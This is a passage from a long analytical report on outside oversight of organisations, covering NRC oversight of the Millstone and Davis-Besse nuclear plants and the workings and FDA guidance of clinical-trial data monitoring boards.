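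Surveys late in 1998 were also favourable, with employees rating 96.6% of the assessed managers as effective at resolving concerns. But these were the company's own surveys, and NRC staff admitted at the January 1999 hearing that they had not interviewed enough workers to draw statistical conclusions and had left that to Little Harbor. Shirley Jackson, who chaired the commission, told them that they should treat this subject as rigorously as a technical inspection.

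### Restart, and the end of the order

On 15 June 1998, after two public hearings, the commissioners authorised the restart of Unit 3, and the reactor started up in July. They required Little Harbor to stay on until they decided otherwise. Northeast chose to decommission Unit 1. Unit 2 was still shut down in January 1999, with 1,256 restart tasks to finish.

That month the NRC staff recommended closing the October order. The programmes had kept working for seven months with little help from Little Harbor, although the staff acknowledged "some fragility" in them. Little Harbor agreed that it could leave. It had once proposed ending the order when Little Harbor's presence no longer made a difference, and Beck said that point had come.

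Northeast wanted to keep hiring Little Harbor for periodic assessments, which required dropping the 12-month ban on future work. The NRC staff did not object, because the firm had been suitably critical and local people trusted it. Beck promised to give each report to the public, the NRC and the company at the same time, and to run a free telephone line for anyone with a concern.

Nothing indicates that the prospect of more work influenced Little Harbor's advice, and by supporting closure it gave up a larger job for a smaller one. Waiving the ban was still a mistake, because such a ban works only if the overseer believes throughout the contract that it will apply, and the next firm in Little Harbor's position would have reason to expect a waiver. The NRC could have kept the reviewer that local groups trusted by leaving the order partly in force, as some of those groups asked.

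The commissioners voted in January and February 1999 to lift the order, and the NRC issued the decision on 9 March, according to its *Commission Voting Record* (1999). Four approved, and Jackson dissented in part because the staff were relying on outside audits that Northeast had only volunteered to commission. She wanted a modified order or a licence amendment to require the audits until the company had finished reorganising and the NRC had decided about Unit 2. The majority relied on the company's commitment, and several commissioners asked the staff for a plan of further inspections. Greta Dicus thought Northeast should have the chance to show its commitment without an order.

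### The doubts of people living nearby

Connecticut had its own citizens' body, the Nuclear Energy Advisory Council. Its vice-chairman, John Markowicz, told the NRC hearing that Little Harbor had done better than he expected. He agreed that it no longer needed to be at the site full time, but he wanted the order to keep it on call until Unit 2 had restarted and the company had finished a reorganisation that was cutting managers from about 126 to 58. Friends of a Safe Millstone, a local group that generally praised the plant's progress, also wanted an outside party to remain available.

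Another of Markowicz's reasons concerned the NRC, whose inspector general had just criticised how its staff handled harassment complaints connected with the dismissal of about a hundred Millstone employees in January 1996. The staff had told Northeast in July 1998, the month Unit 3 restarted, that there was not enough evidence of discrimination. Markowicz estimated that perhaps 5% of workers were still reluctant to use the company's programme. If they no longer trusted the NRC either, they could turn only to Little Harbor.

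Others were angrier. Nancy Burton, speaking for the conservation group Fish Unlimited, called for a congressional investigation and brought statements from two groups that wanted the plant shut down. She criticized Jackson for asking William Travers, who had run the NRC's Millstone office, to respond to the inspector general's report. She also described a public meeting eight days earlier where a Millstone employee who had praised the company's progress in June made new allegations.

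The NRC's replies varied. Jackson said that Travers was only answering a set of written questions and that someone else might review the facts. Commissioners defended his integrity and accepted that the agency's process was flawed, but Commissioner Edward McGaffigan said the case would not have changed his vote on restart. Travers did not think doubts about the NRC were a strong argument for keeping Little Harbor.

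On the order, the staff pointed out that Northeast had kept its programmes working through several stressful years, and an NRC lawyer said the agency could always issue a new order. This was true, but the agency had issued the first order only after company studies had reported the same problems for about five years.

### Restart as leverage, and what lasted

Northeast hired both the outside evaluators of 1995 and Little Harbor, and both told managers that the culture discouraged people from raising problems. The 1995 evaluation led to little change. Little Harbor's reports, however, went straight to the regulator and the public, and the company needed a favourable one before it could sell electricity from Millstone again. The Federal Reserve later put similar pressure on Wells Fargo by limiting the bank's growth, while the NRC chose a lighter remedy at Davis-Besse.

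New leadership is the main rival explanation. Kenyon arrived in September 1996, before the October order, and by May 1998 all but one of the officers and about 85% of the directors below them were new to their jobs. But the valve contractors lost their jobs in the summer of 1997, almost a year after he arrived, so new leadership alone had not stopped retaliation. The new managers, the outside scrutiny and the pressure to restart probably all helped, and nobody can separate their effects.

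Some of the changes were meant to continue after Little Harbor's oversight ended. Northeast rebuilt its offsite committee in 1997 as the Nuclear Safety Assessment Board and brought in senior people from elsewhere in the industry. It increased its audit staff from five to 20 and restored inspection points. NRC inspectors saw quality control staff stop jobs because of questions about proposed sign-off points and the movement of heavy loads. Lochbaum's count of internal auditors' findings, which included Unit 3, was unfavourable, but it ended in January 1998 and so provides little evidence of how the enlarged department performed.

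The plant still had operating problems, even though staff were willing to speak up. Lee Olivier, the new chief nuclear officer, told the commissioners in January 1999 that Unit 3's performance since restart did not meet the company's standards, mainly because of a backlog of repairs outside the safety systems. Four days before the hearing, a trainee operator had blown dust off a circuit card and set off a fire suppression system, and some of the carbon dioxide it released reached the control room. Not all the operators there were qualified to use breathing apparatus, because the company had assumed that the gas could not get in.

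Millstone's workers were much readier to raise concerns through the company's own channels by the end of 1998 than two years before. This is limited evidence of lasting change, because workers could turn to Little Harbor throughout and Northeast still needed the NRC's permission to restart Unit 2. Garde called the company's arrangements for handling concerns "extraordinary" and hoped it could dismantle them over the next two years, as ordinary supervisors learned to do this work. She wanted the arrangements kept at least until the reorganisation and the first refuelling shutdown were over.

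## Davis-Besse: reactor corrosion that internal oversight missed

In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole in the steel head of the reactor vessel. Cooling water had leaked through the crack for years. The water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but also corrodes carbon steel. The plant had quality auditors, an offsite review board and resident NRC inspectors, but none had noticed the damage.

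### A hole in the reactor head

The head is a domed lid, and at Davis-Besse 69 nozzles pass through it, most of them for the machinery that moves the control rods. In early 2001, cracks were found in similar nozzles at the Oconee plant in South Carolina. According to the NRC's *Approval to Restart the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2004), the agency responded that August by requiring the operators of all pressurised water reactors to report on their nozzles. FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC), which ran Davis-Besse, agreed to inspect every nozzle during the plant's next refuelling, in February 2002.

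The inspection found cracks in five nozzles. When workers removed the lower part of one nozzle, they found a cavity about 6.6 inches long and up to five inches wide. It went through the full thickness of the carbon steel, about 6.6 inches, leaving only a stainless steel liner, on average 0.3 inches thick, to hold back water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch. Howard Bergendahl, the plant's vice-president, sent the NRC his *Confirmatory Action Letter Response* (2002) that April, with a report on the causes that replaced the company's preliminary summary from March.

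The liner was there to resist corrosion and had no structural role. The NRC explains that if it had burst, the reactor would have lost coolant and the plant's emergency systems would have started. FENOC's analysis indicated that the liner, as workers found it, would have held. But the acid was still causing corrosion, and nobody knew there was any damage to measure. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary for other nuclear sites, attributes the discovery to chance.

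*Nuclear Regulation* (2004) examines why the regulator missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, wrote the report and considered the corrosion the most serious safety issue at a commercial American reactor since Three Mile Island.

### Signs that people explained away

The damage was hidden but had visible side effects. Bergendahl's report includes photographs of acid deposits from several earlier refuelling shutdowns and treats clogged air coolers and filters as early indicators of the leak. Working notes in the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002) describe how the agency's staff interpreted some of these signs.

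| Sign | Who saw it | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Boric acid on the head at repeated refuellings | Plant staff | Left some of it in place and did not check the metal underneath |
| Rust mixed with the acid in 2000 | Plant staff and an NRC resident inspector | Let the plant return to service without finding the cause |
| Air coolers that needed repeated cleaning | Plant staff and the NRC | NRC staff assumed that a leaking safety valve was responsible |
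| Clogged filters on radiation monitors | Plant staff and the NRC | NRC inspectors discussed the monitors but reached no conclusion |
| Cracked nozzles at Oconee in 2001 | The industry and the NRC | FENOC ran the reactor until February 2002 before inspecting its own |

Most of these signs could be explained by acid dripping onto the head from the nozzle flanges above it. The plant found and repaired leaking flanges at one refuelling after another. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reports that plant staff expected nozzles to crack eventually, but thought it would happen at other plants first because theirs was relatively new. The NRC told FENOC that this attitude amounted to "complete denial".

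The signs together gave much more reason to worry than any one of them alone. Spotting such a pattern was partly the offsite board's job.

### Quality assurance and the safety engineers

At a meeting with the regulator on 15 August 2002, FENOC's chief operating officer, Lew Myers, recalled a warning from quality assurance staff in about 1999. They had told managers that the plant investigated its faults poorly, that the same faults kept recurring, and that nobody was tracking the trends. "As a senior team we didn't do much with that," Myers said, according to the transcript (NRC, 2002).

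In 2000 the quality staff wrongly reported that workers had cleaned the reactor vessel head thoroughly. Myers said the person responsible had obviously never really gone down to the head.

The auditors were right in 1999, but managers ignored them. In 2000 the auditors gave managers false reassurance. More authority might have helped in 1999, but it would not have helped in 2000, because the auditors believed the reactor head was clean and so had no reason to stop the plant. Lochbaum had found internal auditors performing poorly at ten other plants, and he too suspected that they were looking at the wrong things.

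In its slides for the same meeting, *Management and Human Performance Root Causes* (2002), FENOC acknowledged that staff had documented problems but that people at every level had failed to act on them effectively. The company blamed managers in its wider analysis for focusing on production and doing the minimum to satisfy the rules. It also wrote a root-cause report on quality assurance, dated 10 September 2002.

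Davis-Besse once had an independent safety engineering group, of the kind the NRC asked for after Three Mile Island, but it no longer existed by 2002. Shortly before the refuelling in 2000, managers asked the group whether they could postpone a modification to the structure around the head until the plant's fourteenth refuelling. The modification would have given inspectors better access. The engineers seemed uneasy and asked whether the work could happen at the twelfth or thirteenth refuelling, but they eventually agreed to the delay. Workers found the cavity during the thirteenth refuelling, before the modification was due.

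John Grobe, who chaired the NRC panel that oversaw the plant's recovery, concluded at the meeting that even the independent group was focused on production. A member of FENOC's investigating team agreed, at least about this decision. The engineers were outside the plant's production chain of command, yet they gave way to its schedule. They objected only mildly, so managers were free to carry on, reassured by an independent group's approval.

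The plant also had a corrective action review board, which checked how staff dealt with reported faults. Steve Loehlein, who led the company's investigation, had sat on the equivalent board at another FENOC plant, Beaver Valley. That board met weekly and examined many minor reports, while the Davis-Besse board met about monthly and looked mainly at the more serious ones. The company's common procedure let each plant make these choices.

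### The company's nuclear review board

FENOC called its offsite committee the Company Nuclear Safety Review Board. The company brought in Darrell Eisenhut to assess the board. An evaluation dated 13 August 2002 was one of seven assessments the company made of its management and staff. Two days later, Myers told the NRC that the company would probably make some changes to the board.

Myers described only one weakness, the timing of the board's visits. The board met regularly but normally stayed away during refuelling shutdowns because the plant was too busy. FENOC was considering bringing in some members during shutdowns to watch staff carry out programmes such as the boric acid inspections. Myers doubted that many other companies did this.

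The timing matters because workers inspect and clean the head while the reactor is shut down. Board members who were elsewhere had to rely on what others told them about its condition. If they read the quality department's report in 2000, they would have been given the false impression that the head was clean. Reviewers who rely on reports can all repeat one person's mistake, and another committee does not help if it reads the same reports.

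The board did not prevent the corrosion, but the public statements do not establish how much it knew about the deposits or whether its members challenged management. The NRC's restart letter lists the evaluation of the board but does not give the findings, and Myers did not describe them beyond his remarks about visits. The board may have failed to ask, received misleading answers, or given advice that managers ignored.

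*Minutes of Internal Meeting of the Davis-Besse Oversight Panel* (Grobe, 2003) records that the root-cause report on the offsite committee was not available when NRC inspectors visited in October 2002, two months after the date on FENOC's evaluation. In inspection report 02-15, issued in February 2003, the NRC found that FENOC's initial analyses were too narrow to identify possible causes in engineering and corporate support, and did not connect the problems with one another. After FENOC did more work, the NRC accepted the analyses as a whole in report 02-18 that July. The NRC was judging the quality of FENOC's investigation, so its acceptance did not mean that it thought the committee had performed well.

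FENOC had also used the board in the investigation behind its April 2002 report. Five of the seven investigators worked at Davis-Besse, and the other two came from Beaver Valley. Two more people, John B. Martin of the corporate review board and E. J. Galbreath of INPO, assessed management's decisions.

Martin was an understandable choice because a member of the review board knows the company and is used to questioning its managers. But he was also helping to explain a failure that his own board had not prevented. The April report has sections on plant programmes and management decisions, but none on the review board or quality assurance. The company covered those later in separate reports, and this sequence does not show that Martin influenced what the April report left out. Still, a company could easily avoid this conflict of interest by choosing someone from outside its existing oversight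 bodies.

### The regulator's failure and the GAO report

GAO concluded that the NRC should have identified or prevented the corrosion but did not, because its oversight failed to produce accurate information. According to the trade magazine EHS Today, the agency's own task force had found in September 2002 that the NRC, the plant and the industry had all failed to follow up relevant experience from other reactors. The task force made 51 recommendations, and the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* records that senior managers endorsed all but two.

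The NRC had also considered closing the reactor before anyone knew about the cavity. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), a group critical of nuclear power, describes the episode in *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*. In 2001 the NRC staff prepared an order that would have required the plant to shut down by 31 December. They then compromised with FENOC and let the plant operate until 16 February 2002.

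GAO made five recommendations, and the NRC disagreed with two. One was to develop more ways to identify safety problems early, and the other was to write guidance for deciding whether to shut down a plant. GAO considered the NRC's objections but stood by both.

Earlier detection would probably have made more difference at Davis-Besse than a firmer decision in 2001, which would have closed the reactor only about seven weeks sooner. By then the acid had been corroding the steel for several years. The dispute about shutdown guidance still matters for oversight more generally. The NRC clearly had the authority to stop the reactor, and its staff had prepared an order, but such authority is of little use if the people who hold it lack good information or are too willing to wait.

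### Why the NRC ordered outside assessments

The plant stayed shut for two years while FENOC replaced the reactor head and reorganised its management. Myers told the NRC in 2002 that FENOC would not ask to restart the plant until a panel of mostly outside experts was comfortable with the company's progress. The panel reported to him and two other senior executives. In December 2002 Grobe attended a meeting of what appears to be the same panel and noted that its tone had become "less intrusive and more cost focused".

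According to the minutes, FENOC had replaced the board that checked its engineering work, and the new chairman was the quality assurance manager who had reviewed an earlier inspection of the reactor head. Members of the NRC panel questioned the choice.

On 23 November 2003, FENOC told the NRC that the plant and its staff were ready to operate safely, apart from a few remaining jobs. The two sides had to postpone a meeting planned for 18 December to discuss restart, because equipment failed and NRC inspectors found more problems. According to the NRC's closure notes (2004), inspectors who examined the company's system for correcting faults found inadequate evaluations that rested on preconceived conclusions.

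The same notes also describe FENOC's new employee concerns programme as much better than the one it replaced. In surveys, about 95% of staff said they understood their duty to raise safety issues. The NRC was less sure that the company could recognise its own weaknesses, because FENOC had declared itself ready and then failed an inspection within weeks.

When the NRC approved the restart on 8 March 2004, it also ordered FENOC to hire outside organisations to assess its operations, engineering, corrective action programme and safety culture every year for five years. The company had consented to the order in February and given up its right to a hearing.

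FENOC chose and paid the assessors. Ninety days before each assessment, it had to send the NRC their names and qualifications and explain what they would examine and in how much depth. This gave the NRC time to object, but the order did not require the NRC's approval. FENOC had 45 days after each assessment to submit all the results, along with plans to fix any problems that needed action.

The Millstone order had given the NRC much more control, including a veto over the choice of overseer. At Davis-Besse, unlike at Millstone, the company received the assessors' results before the NRC did, and the plant was already free to run. The assessors came once a year for each subject, so workers had no permanent outside presence to turn to.

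A lighter arrangement made some sense in 2004, because the NRC had already spent two years inspecting the plant and planned to keep its special oversight panel in place after the restart. The order also required FENOC to shut down the reactor partway through its next operating cycle and inspect the bare metal of the vessel. If inspectors found signs of leaking coolant, the company had to telephone the NRC within 24 hours. A new hole in the vessel head would be harder to dispute than an outside assessor's findings about safety culture.

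### What the assessors reported

Assessing four subjects a year for five years would make 20 assessments. The NRC's public index to the case, *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, lists the completion of the order's requirements.

FENOC had already used outside assessors before the NRC ordered it to. In February 2003, consultants carried out the work for Performance, Safety, and Health Associates' *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2003), which the company had promised as part of its restart plan. The NRC's own team for inspecting management and safety culture also included two outside consultants (NRC, 2004). One was a J. Beck, apparently the John Beck who had led Little Harbor's oversight of Millstone.

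The first engineering assessment under the order used the procedure the NRC had set. FENOC submitted the assessment plan on 12 July 2004, and the assessors followed it. They identified areas for improvement, and FENOC sent the results and its action plans for these areas to the NRC with *Confirmatory Order Independent Assessment Engineering Programs Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station*.

Three years later the result was much better for the company. *2007 Independent Assessment, Engineering Programs Effectiveness, Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (Bezilla, 2007) reported that the assessors found no problem serious enough to count as an area for improvement, so FENOC sent the NRC no action plans with the results.

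Engineering at the plant may well have improved between 2004 and 2007. The assessors may also have become more lenient with the company that selected and paid them, as auditors did in Gujarat, although nothing suggests that this happened here. The critical 2004 report gives more reason to trust the assessors than the favourable 2007 one, because in it they criticised a client in its first year back in operation. To check the accuracy of the 2007 report, the NRC would have needed to examine some of the same engineering work itself.

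## How data and safety monitoring boards work in clinical trials

A clinical trial's data and safety monitoring board (DSMB), also called a data monitoring committee, sees results that the trial's sponsor is not supposed to see. The review boards at nuclear plants, by contrast, relied on reports that the plant's own staff had written.

### Why the sponsor should not look

A typical drug trial randomly assigns patients to a group that gets the new drug or a control group that gets a placebo or the standard treatment. Blinding means hiding who is in which group, usually from the patients, their doctors and the sponsor's staff. An interim analysis compares the groups before the trial ends, so whoever reads it learns which treatment seems better.

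Knowledge of interim results can spoil a trial. The FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) gives the example of a doctor who learns of an early trend and starts recruiting different patients. Trials can last for years, and a sponsor may have a good reason to change one partway through, such as the results of another company's study. But if its managers have seen the interim results, nobody can tell whether they chose the change because it would favour their drug. The FDA warns that it may be impossible to measure or correct the resulting bias. Even an employee who tries to keep the results secret might reveal them through a facial expression.

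Someone has to look at the unblinded data while a trial is running, because the drug may be killing people. Reviewing patients one at a time often won't reveal this. Diabetics have more heart attacks than other people, so one heart attack in a trial of a diabetes drug doesn't show that the drug caused it. If the drug group has far more heart attacks than the control group, the drug is probably the cause, but only someone who knows which patients are in which group can see the difference.

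In 1967 a group of outside advisers to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) recommended formal committees to monitor trials. They thought that people who had designed or were running a trial might not be objective about early signs of trouble. Government agencies used such boards first, and drug companies adopted them widely from the 1990s.

Other groups watch a trial too. An institutional review board, the ethics committee that approves research at one or more hospitals, checks that the risks to patients remain reasonable. A steering committee may run the trial from day to day, and site monitors check patients' records. Since these groups normally don't see results broken down by treatment, the monitoring board is often the only one that can weigh a drug's harms against its benefits.

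Staying blind also benefits the sponsor, which can change the trial without arousing suspicion. The FDA notes that staying blind may also prevent securities law problems, since executives who do not know how a drug is doing cannot trade on that information.

### Charter, members and money

A board works under a charter, a written set of rules that the sponsor and the board agree on, ideally before the first patient enrols. The charter sets out when the board meets, who may attend, who prepares the reports and what results would justify stopping the trial early. Fixing these rules in advance makes it harder to adjust them later to suit the data. The FDA may ask to see the charter before the first interim analysis.

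The sponsor or its steering committee usually appoints the board's members, and the sponsor pays them. A board can have as few as three members. Most are doctors who specialise in the disease being studied, and at least one is a statistician. If the trial is unusually risky, the board may include a medical ethicist.

A drug company therefore chooses and pays its own overseers, much as the factories in Gujarat did before Duflo and colleagues changed the system. In 2006 the FDA acknowledged that this makes boards "rarely, if ever, entirely independent of the sponsor". To limit members' other ties, it recommended that they generally have no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor apart from their fee, and no other role in the trial. It also said that doctors who enrol patients in the trial should not serve on its board.

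In *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2024), a draft revision of its guidance, the FDA extends the rule on financial ties to cover ties to the sponsor's direct competitors. It also considers people with strong opinions about the treatment usually unsuitable as members, even if they have no financial stake. Under the draft, the board's charter should explain how the sponsor can remove members or disband the board, and how the sponsor will tell the FDA its reasons.

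Strict independence rules can exclude the people who know most, because experts in a disease have often worked with the companies that develop drugs for it. The FDA's solution is to let the sponsor's staff and the trial's doctors share what they know with the board, but to restrict which meetings they attend and which data they see.

### The statistician and the closed session

An independent statistician or small statistical team normally analyses the raw data for the board. They use the list of who got which treatment to compare the trial groups, then write a report. The independent statistician presents the results to the board but does not vote. The board's own statistician is a full member who can question the analysis.

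The FDA prefers that an outside statistician with no part in decisions about changing the trial prepare the report. The statistician who designed the trial knows it best, but also attends meetings about such changes, and after preparing the report would know which option was most likely to make the drug look effective. The FDA acknowledges that an outside statistician hired by the sponsor may feel some of the same pressures as an employee.

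The report and the meeting each have an open part and a closed part. In the open session, the sponsor's representatives and the trial's lead doctors can discuss recruitment, dropouts and late data with the board. They see figures for the whole trial, but not for each treatment. They then leave, and the board discusses how the treatments compare, with only the independent statistician present. It keeps separate minutes of this closed session, which normally stay confidential until the trial ends.

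Printed reports often label the treatments A and B in case someone loses a copy. The statistician can send board members the key separately. In 2006 the FDA advised that boards should have the key, although some experts thought members would be more objective without it. A board that doesn't know which group is taking the new drug cannot properly judge whether the drug's benefits justify its side effects.

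### The recommendation and the sponsor's decision

After most meetings, the board recommends that the trial continue as designed. Its written report can be a single sentence, so the sponsor learns very little about the results. The board can also recommend stopping the trial, pausing enrolment, lowering the dose, excluding patients at particular risk, or telling participants about a newly discovered danger. In those cases, it gives its reasons and only as much data as the sponsor needs to decide.

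The board advises the sponsor, which must make the final decision. The FDA wrote in 2006 that it would "rarely, if ever" tell a sponsor which decision to make. Neither version of the guidance gives figures on how often sponsors reject a board's advice, but they probably do so rarely, because they have strong reasons to accept it.

One reason is that the sponsor knows less than the board. Executives who disagree with a recommendation must either reject it without seeing the full results or ask to see them and risk compromising the trial. Rejecting a safety warning also leaves a record. If the warning concerns serious and unexpected harm, the sponsor must determine whether it has to report the finding to the FDA and to the doctors running the trial. The FDA asks sponsors to report every safety recommendation, including those about milder side effects. An ethics committee that learns of the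 board's advice can act on it at the hospitals it oversees. If patients were later harmed, a written warning that the sponsor had ignored would be very damaging in court.

Braithwaite wanted overruled inspectors to report to the regulator themselves, but in a clinical trial the sponsor is responsible for reporting. The FDA can request the board's records, but usually does so after the trial ends.

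The sponsor is also under less pressure to comply when the board recommends stopping a trial because the drug doesn't seem to work. That recommendation doesn't necessarily involve any serious harm, so it may not trigger a safety report. A small company with only one product might be tempted to continue the trial and hope for better results.

### Why repeated looks need stricter limits

The more often a board looks at a trial's results, the more likely it is to mistake chance for a real effect. Statisticians measure the difference between two groups with a z-score, which is the difference divided by its standard error. The standard error is the amount by which the groups would typically differ by chance alone. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below -1.96, which happens only 5% of the time when a drug has no effect.

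The 5% figure applies to a single look at the data. If the board looks five times at equal intervals and uses a threshold of 1.96 each time, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14%. With five separate trials it would be 23%, but each look at the same trial includes all the earlier patients, so the results of successive looks tend to agree.

In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a widely used solution that sets very high limits at first and lowers them as data accumulate. For five equally spaced looks, the limit at look k is 2.04 × √(5/k), which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%.

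| Look | Chance of a false alarm by this point, using 1.96 every time | O'Brien–Fleming limit | Chance of passing that limit at this look if the drug has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.56 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 2 | 8% | 3.23 | 1 in 800 |
| 3 | 11% | 2.63 | 1 in 120 |
| 4 | 13% | 2.28 | 1 in 44 |
| 5 | 14% | 2.04 | 1 in 24 |

The early limits are strict because estimates based on a few patients are unstable. The final limit is only slightly above 1.96, so the sponsor loses little by letting the board review the data early.

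### One invented trial

Suppose a company is testing a heart drug on 10,000 patients, half of whom get a placebo. The board will look at the number of deaths each time another 2,000 patients complete a year of treatment.

At the first look, each group has 1,000 patients, and 100 have died in the placebo group and 70 in the drug group. The death rates are 10% and 7%, a difference of three percentage points. The standard error is about 1.25 points, so z is 3 ÷ 1.25, or 2.4. That would be significant if this were the only look, but it is far below the limit of 4.56. The result would pass that limit only if the drug group had 46 deaths or fewer. The board recommends that the trial continue, and the company does not learn that the drug group has had 30 fewer deaths.

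At the second look, there are 2,000 patients in each group, with 200 deaths on the placebo and 140 on the drug. The death rates haven't changed, but with twice as many patients the standard error has fallen to about 0.88 percentage points, and z is now 3.4. This is above the limit of 3.23, so the board would normally recommend stopping the trial and offering the placebo patients the drug.

The board doesn't have to do so. If the drug group also had an unexpected number of strokes, the members might want more data before deciding that the drug was worth taking. The FDA expects them to use their own judgement and treat the limits as guidelines. They have less freedom to stop a trial before the result reaches a limit. If the board had stopped the trial at the first look because 30 fewer deaths seemed impressive, the 5% guarantee would no longer hold and the result would be hard to interpret.

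Boards can also stop a trial for futility, meaning it is very unlikely to show a benefit even if it runs to the end. If both groups had the same death rate at the third look, the board might calculate the chance that the trial would still show a worthwhile effect once the remaining patients were included. Stopping spares patients a useless treatment, but it could also mean abandoning a drug that works slowly.

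### Looser limits for harm

If the first look had instead shown 100 deaths on the drug and 70 on the placebo, the z-score would again have been 2.4, but in the direction of harm. Few boards would want to wait for it to reach 4.56. The FDA considers it usually appropriate to stop a trial on less proof of harm than of benefit.

The two mistakes have different consequences. If the board wrongly concludes that a drug works, doctors may give it to many people for years. If it wrongly concludes that a new drug is dangerous, patients outside the trial continue without it and those in the trial return to ordinary care. A board that used 1.96 as its limit for harm at all five looks would have about a 7% chance of stopping the trial of a drug that made no difference to the death rate. Many people would accept that risk to protect the patients in the trial.

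A looser limit is less suitable when a drug seems to save lives but also has a serious side effect. The board may need a precise estimate of the side effect, and stopping at the first bad sign could deprive people of a valuable treatment. Members also compare many kinds of side effect, and some will look worse in the drug group by chance.

### When American rules require a board

FDA regulations require a monitoring board only for emergency research that enrolls some patients without consent because they cannot give it, such as people who arrive at a hospital unconscious. An independent board is one of the conditions such a trial must meet before an ethics committee can approve it. The NIH and other government agencies that fund research also require boards for some of their trials.

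Otherwise, the sponsor decides whether to have a board. In 2006 the FDA generally recommended one for any controlled trial that compared rates of death or serious illness. It suggested considering one if the treatment might be toxic, if the patients were children or otherwise vulnerable, or if the trial was large and long. A short trial may end before a board can meet, but the sponsor can build in pauses so that the board can review one group of patients before the next begins treatment.

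### The 2006 guidance and the 2024 draft

The 2024 draft reflects the spread of monitoring boards to smaller trials, rare diseases and earlier stages of research. Some boards now oversee all the trials of one drug. Several differences between the two versions affect a board's independence and reach.

| | 2006 guidance | 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Not recommended for most trials, and rarely needed in early ones | Strongly recommended where patients risk death or serious illness; no general advice against boards in early trials |
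| Independence | A matter of degree, because the sponsor picks and pays the members | Exists when members have no other role in the trial and no significant ties to the sponsor |
| Unblinded analysis | Preferably by an outsider, though a sponsor's employee may do it behind secure barriers | By a clearly separated statistician, preferably from outside |
| Closed session | Normally members and the statistician; if the sponsor's staff attend, the board should be able to meet alone | Members and the statistician |
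| Direct contact with the FDA | In rare cases, about urgent concerns | When the FDA has important safety information |

The draft is stricter about who sees the data. The 2006 guidance listed precautions, such as asking the board written yes-or-no questions, for sponsors that felt they had to see interim results for planning. The draft omits this list.

The older version acknowledged that full independence is almost impossible, partly because the sponsor appoints and pays the board. The draft still allows this arrangement but omits the acknowledgement. A sponsor could follow the new definition exactly and still choose members it expected to be sympathetic.

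*How to Run DMC?* (Tobolowsky, Li and Clissold, 2024), a commentary on FDA law, suggests that the FDA may want a larger role in its dealings with boards. It also points out that a board can help a sponsor keep a trial going. Reviewers who look only at side effects may find a serious risk that the sponsor must report, while a board that also sees the benefits may conclude that the trial should continue.

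The FDA has not finalized the draft. In July 2026 it still described the draft as not in effect, and in September its website still listed the 2006 guidance as final. Neither document is binding, except where it refers to existing regulations.

### Objections to the draft

The public had until April 2024 to comment on the FDA's new guidance. Most of the objections described in *Industry advises practical fixes for new FDA guidance on data monitoring committees* (Hayes, 2024) came from companies and their trade associations, which broadly accepted monitoring boards but wanted more flexible rules.

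The drug industry's association, PhRMA, argued that too few qualified people were available for the conflict-of-interest rules to be applied strictly. The Korean company Samsung Bioepis made a similar point about rare diseases and suggested relying more on disclosure. The shortage may well be real, and the membership of the Palisades board shows that the nuclear industry has the same difficulty. But disclosure reveals a conflict without removing it. Allowing exceptions for particular diseases would be safer than relaxing the rules for every trial.

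PhRMA also wanted separate advice for early trials, in which the sponsor's researchers often need to see the data as they arrive, so a separate statistician may be unnecessary. Going without one is reasonable when the trial is exploratory and everyone already knows who is taking the drug, though patients may still benefit if an outsider considers whether the risks are acceptable.

The medical device association AdvaMed objected to a passage in an FDA draft that says people reviewing certain safety data should not see effectiveness data. The passage mentions monitoring boards as one possible reviewer, but elsewhere the draft says that boards need both kinds of data. The drug company Regeneron also asked for clearer wording. They were right to object, because a board that sees only harms may stop a drug that saves more people than it hurts.

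PhRMA also wanted the FDA to confirm that a sponsor need not tighten its final statistical test to guard against false positives just because the board sees effectiveness data during routine safety reviews. That is sound if the board cannot stop the trial early for benefit. But the FDA pointed out in 2006 that a board could always find early results persuasive enough to recommend stopping, even if nobody had planned for this.

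The FDA's 2006 guidance suggested that some boards might include a person with the disease or a close relative, who would not be taking part in the trial. The draft omits this suggestion, and the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation asked the FDA to restore it. Such a member could help the board judge which side effects patients would accept in return for a longer life.

### The international guideline

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators agree on common standards, finished revising its guideline on good clinical practice in January 2025. The revision took effect in the European Union that July, and the FDA (2025) announced it as final American guidance on 9 September.

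The European Medicines Agency's edition of *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (EMA, 2026) covers the whole conduct of a trial and discusses monitoring boards only briefly. Under the guideline, a sponsor "may consider" setting up a board to review safety and effectiveness and recommend whether to continue the trial. This is weaker than the FDA's strong recommendation to use a board in trials where patients could die or become seriously ill.

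The guideline requires members to have relevant expertise and "managed conflicts of interest", wording that allows the flexibility PhRMA and Samsung Bioepis wanted. The board should have written procedures and document its decisions. The sponsor should record who may see unblinded information, when and why, and staff who deal with the hospitals should not normally have access to it.

The guideline also advises regulators not to ask routinely for a sponsor's internal audit reports, so that the auditors remain independent and useful. Regulators can still request a report if they suspect serious violations or need it for legal proceedings. The FDA adopted a similar policy decades ago for quality assurance units in laboratories. It has made no such commitment about monitoring boards, and once a trial is complete it may ask for their minutes and the data behind each interim analysis.

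## Clinical trials that tested their monitoring boards

Monitoring boards faced hard decisions in four well-known trials. Two found that promising heart drugs were killing patients. A third saw extra heart problems among people taking the painkiller Vioxx and let the trial continue. The fourth told government officials that a vaccine maker had published outdated results.

### Heart drugs that increased deaths

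In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats had a much higher risk of dying. The drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine suppressed the extra beats very well, and American regulators had approved the first two for serious cases. Many doctors assumed that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths, although no trial had shown this.

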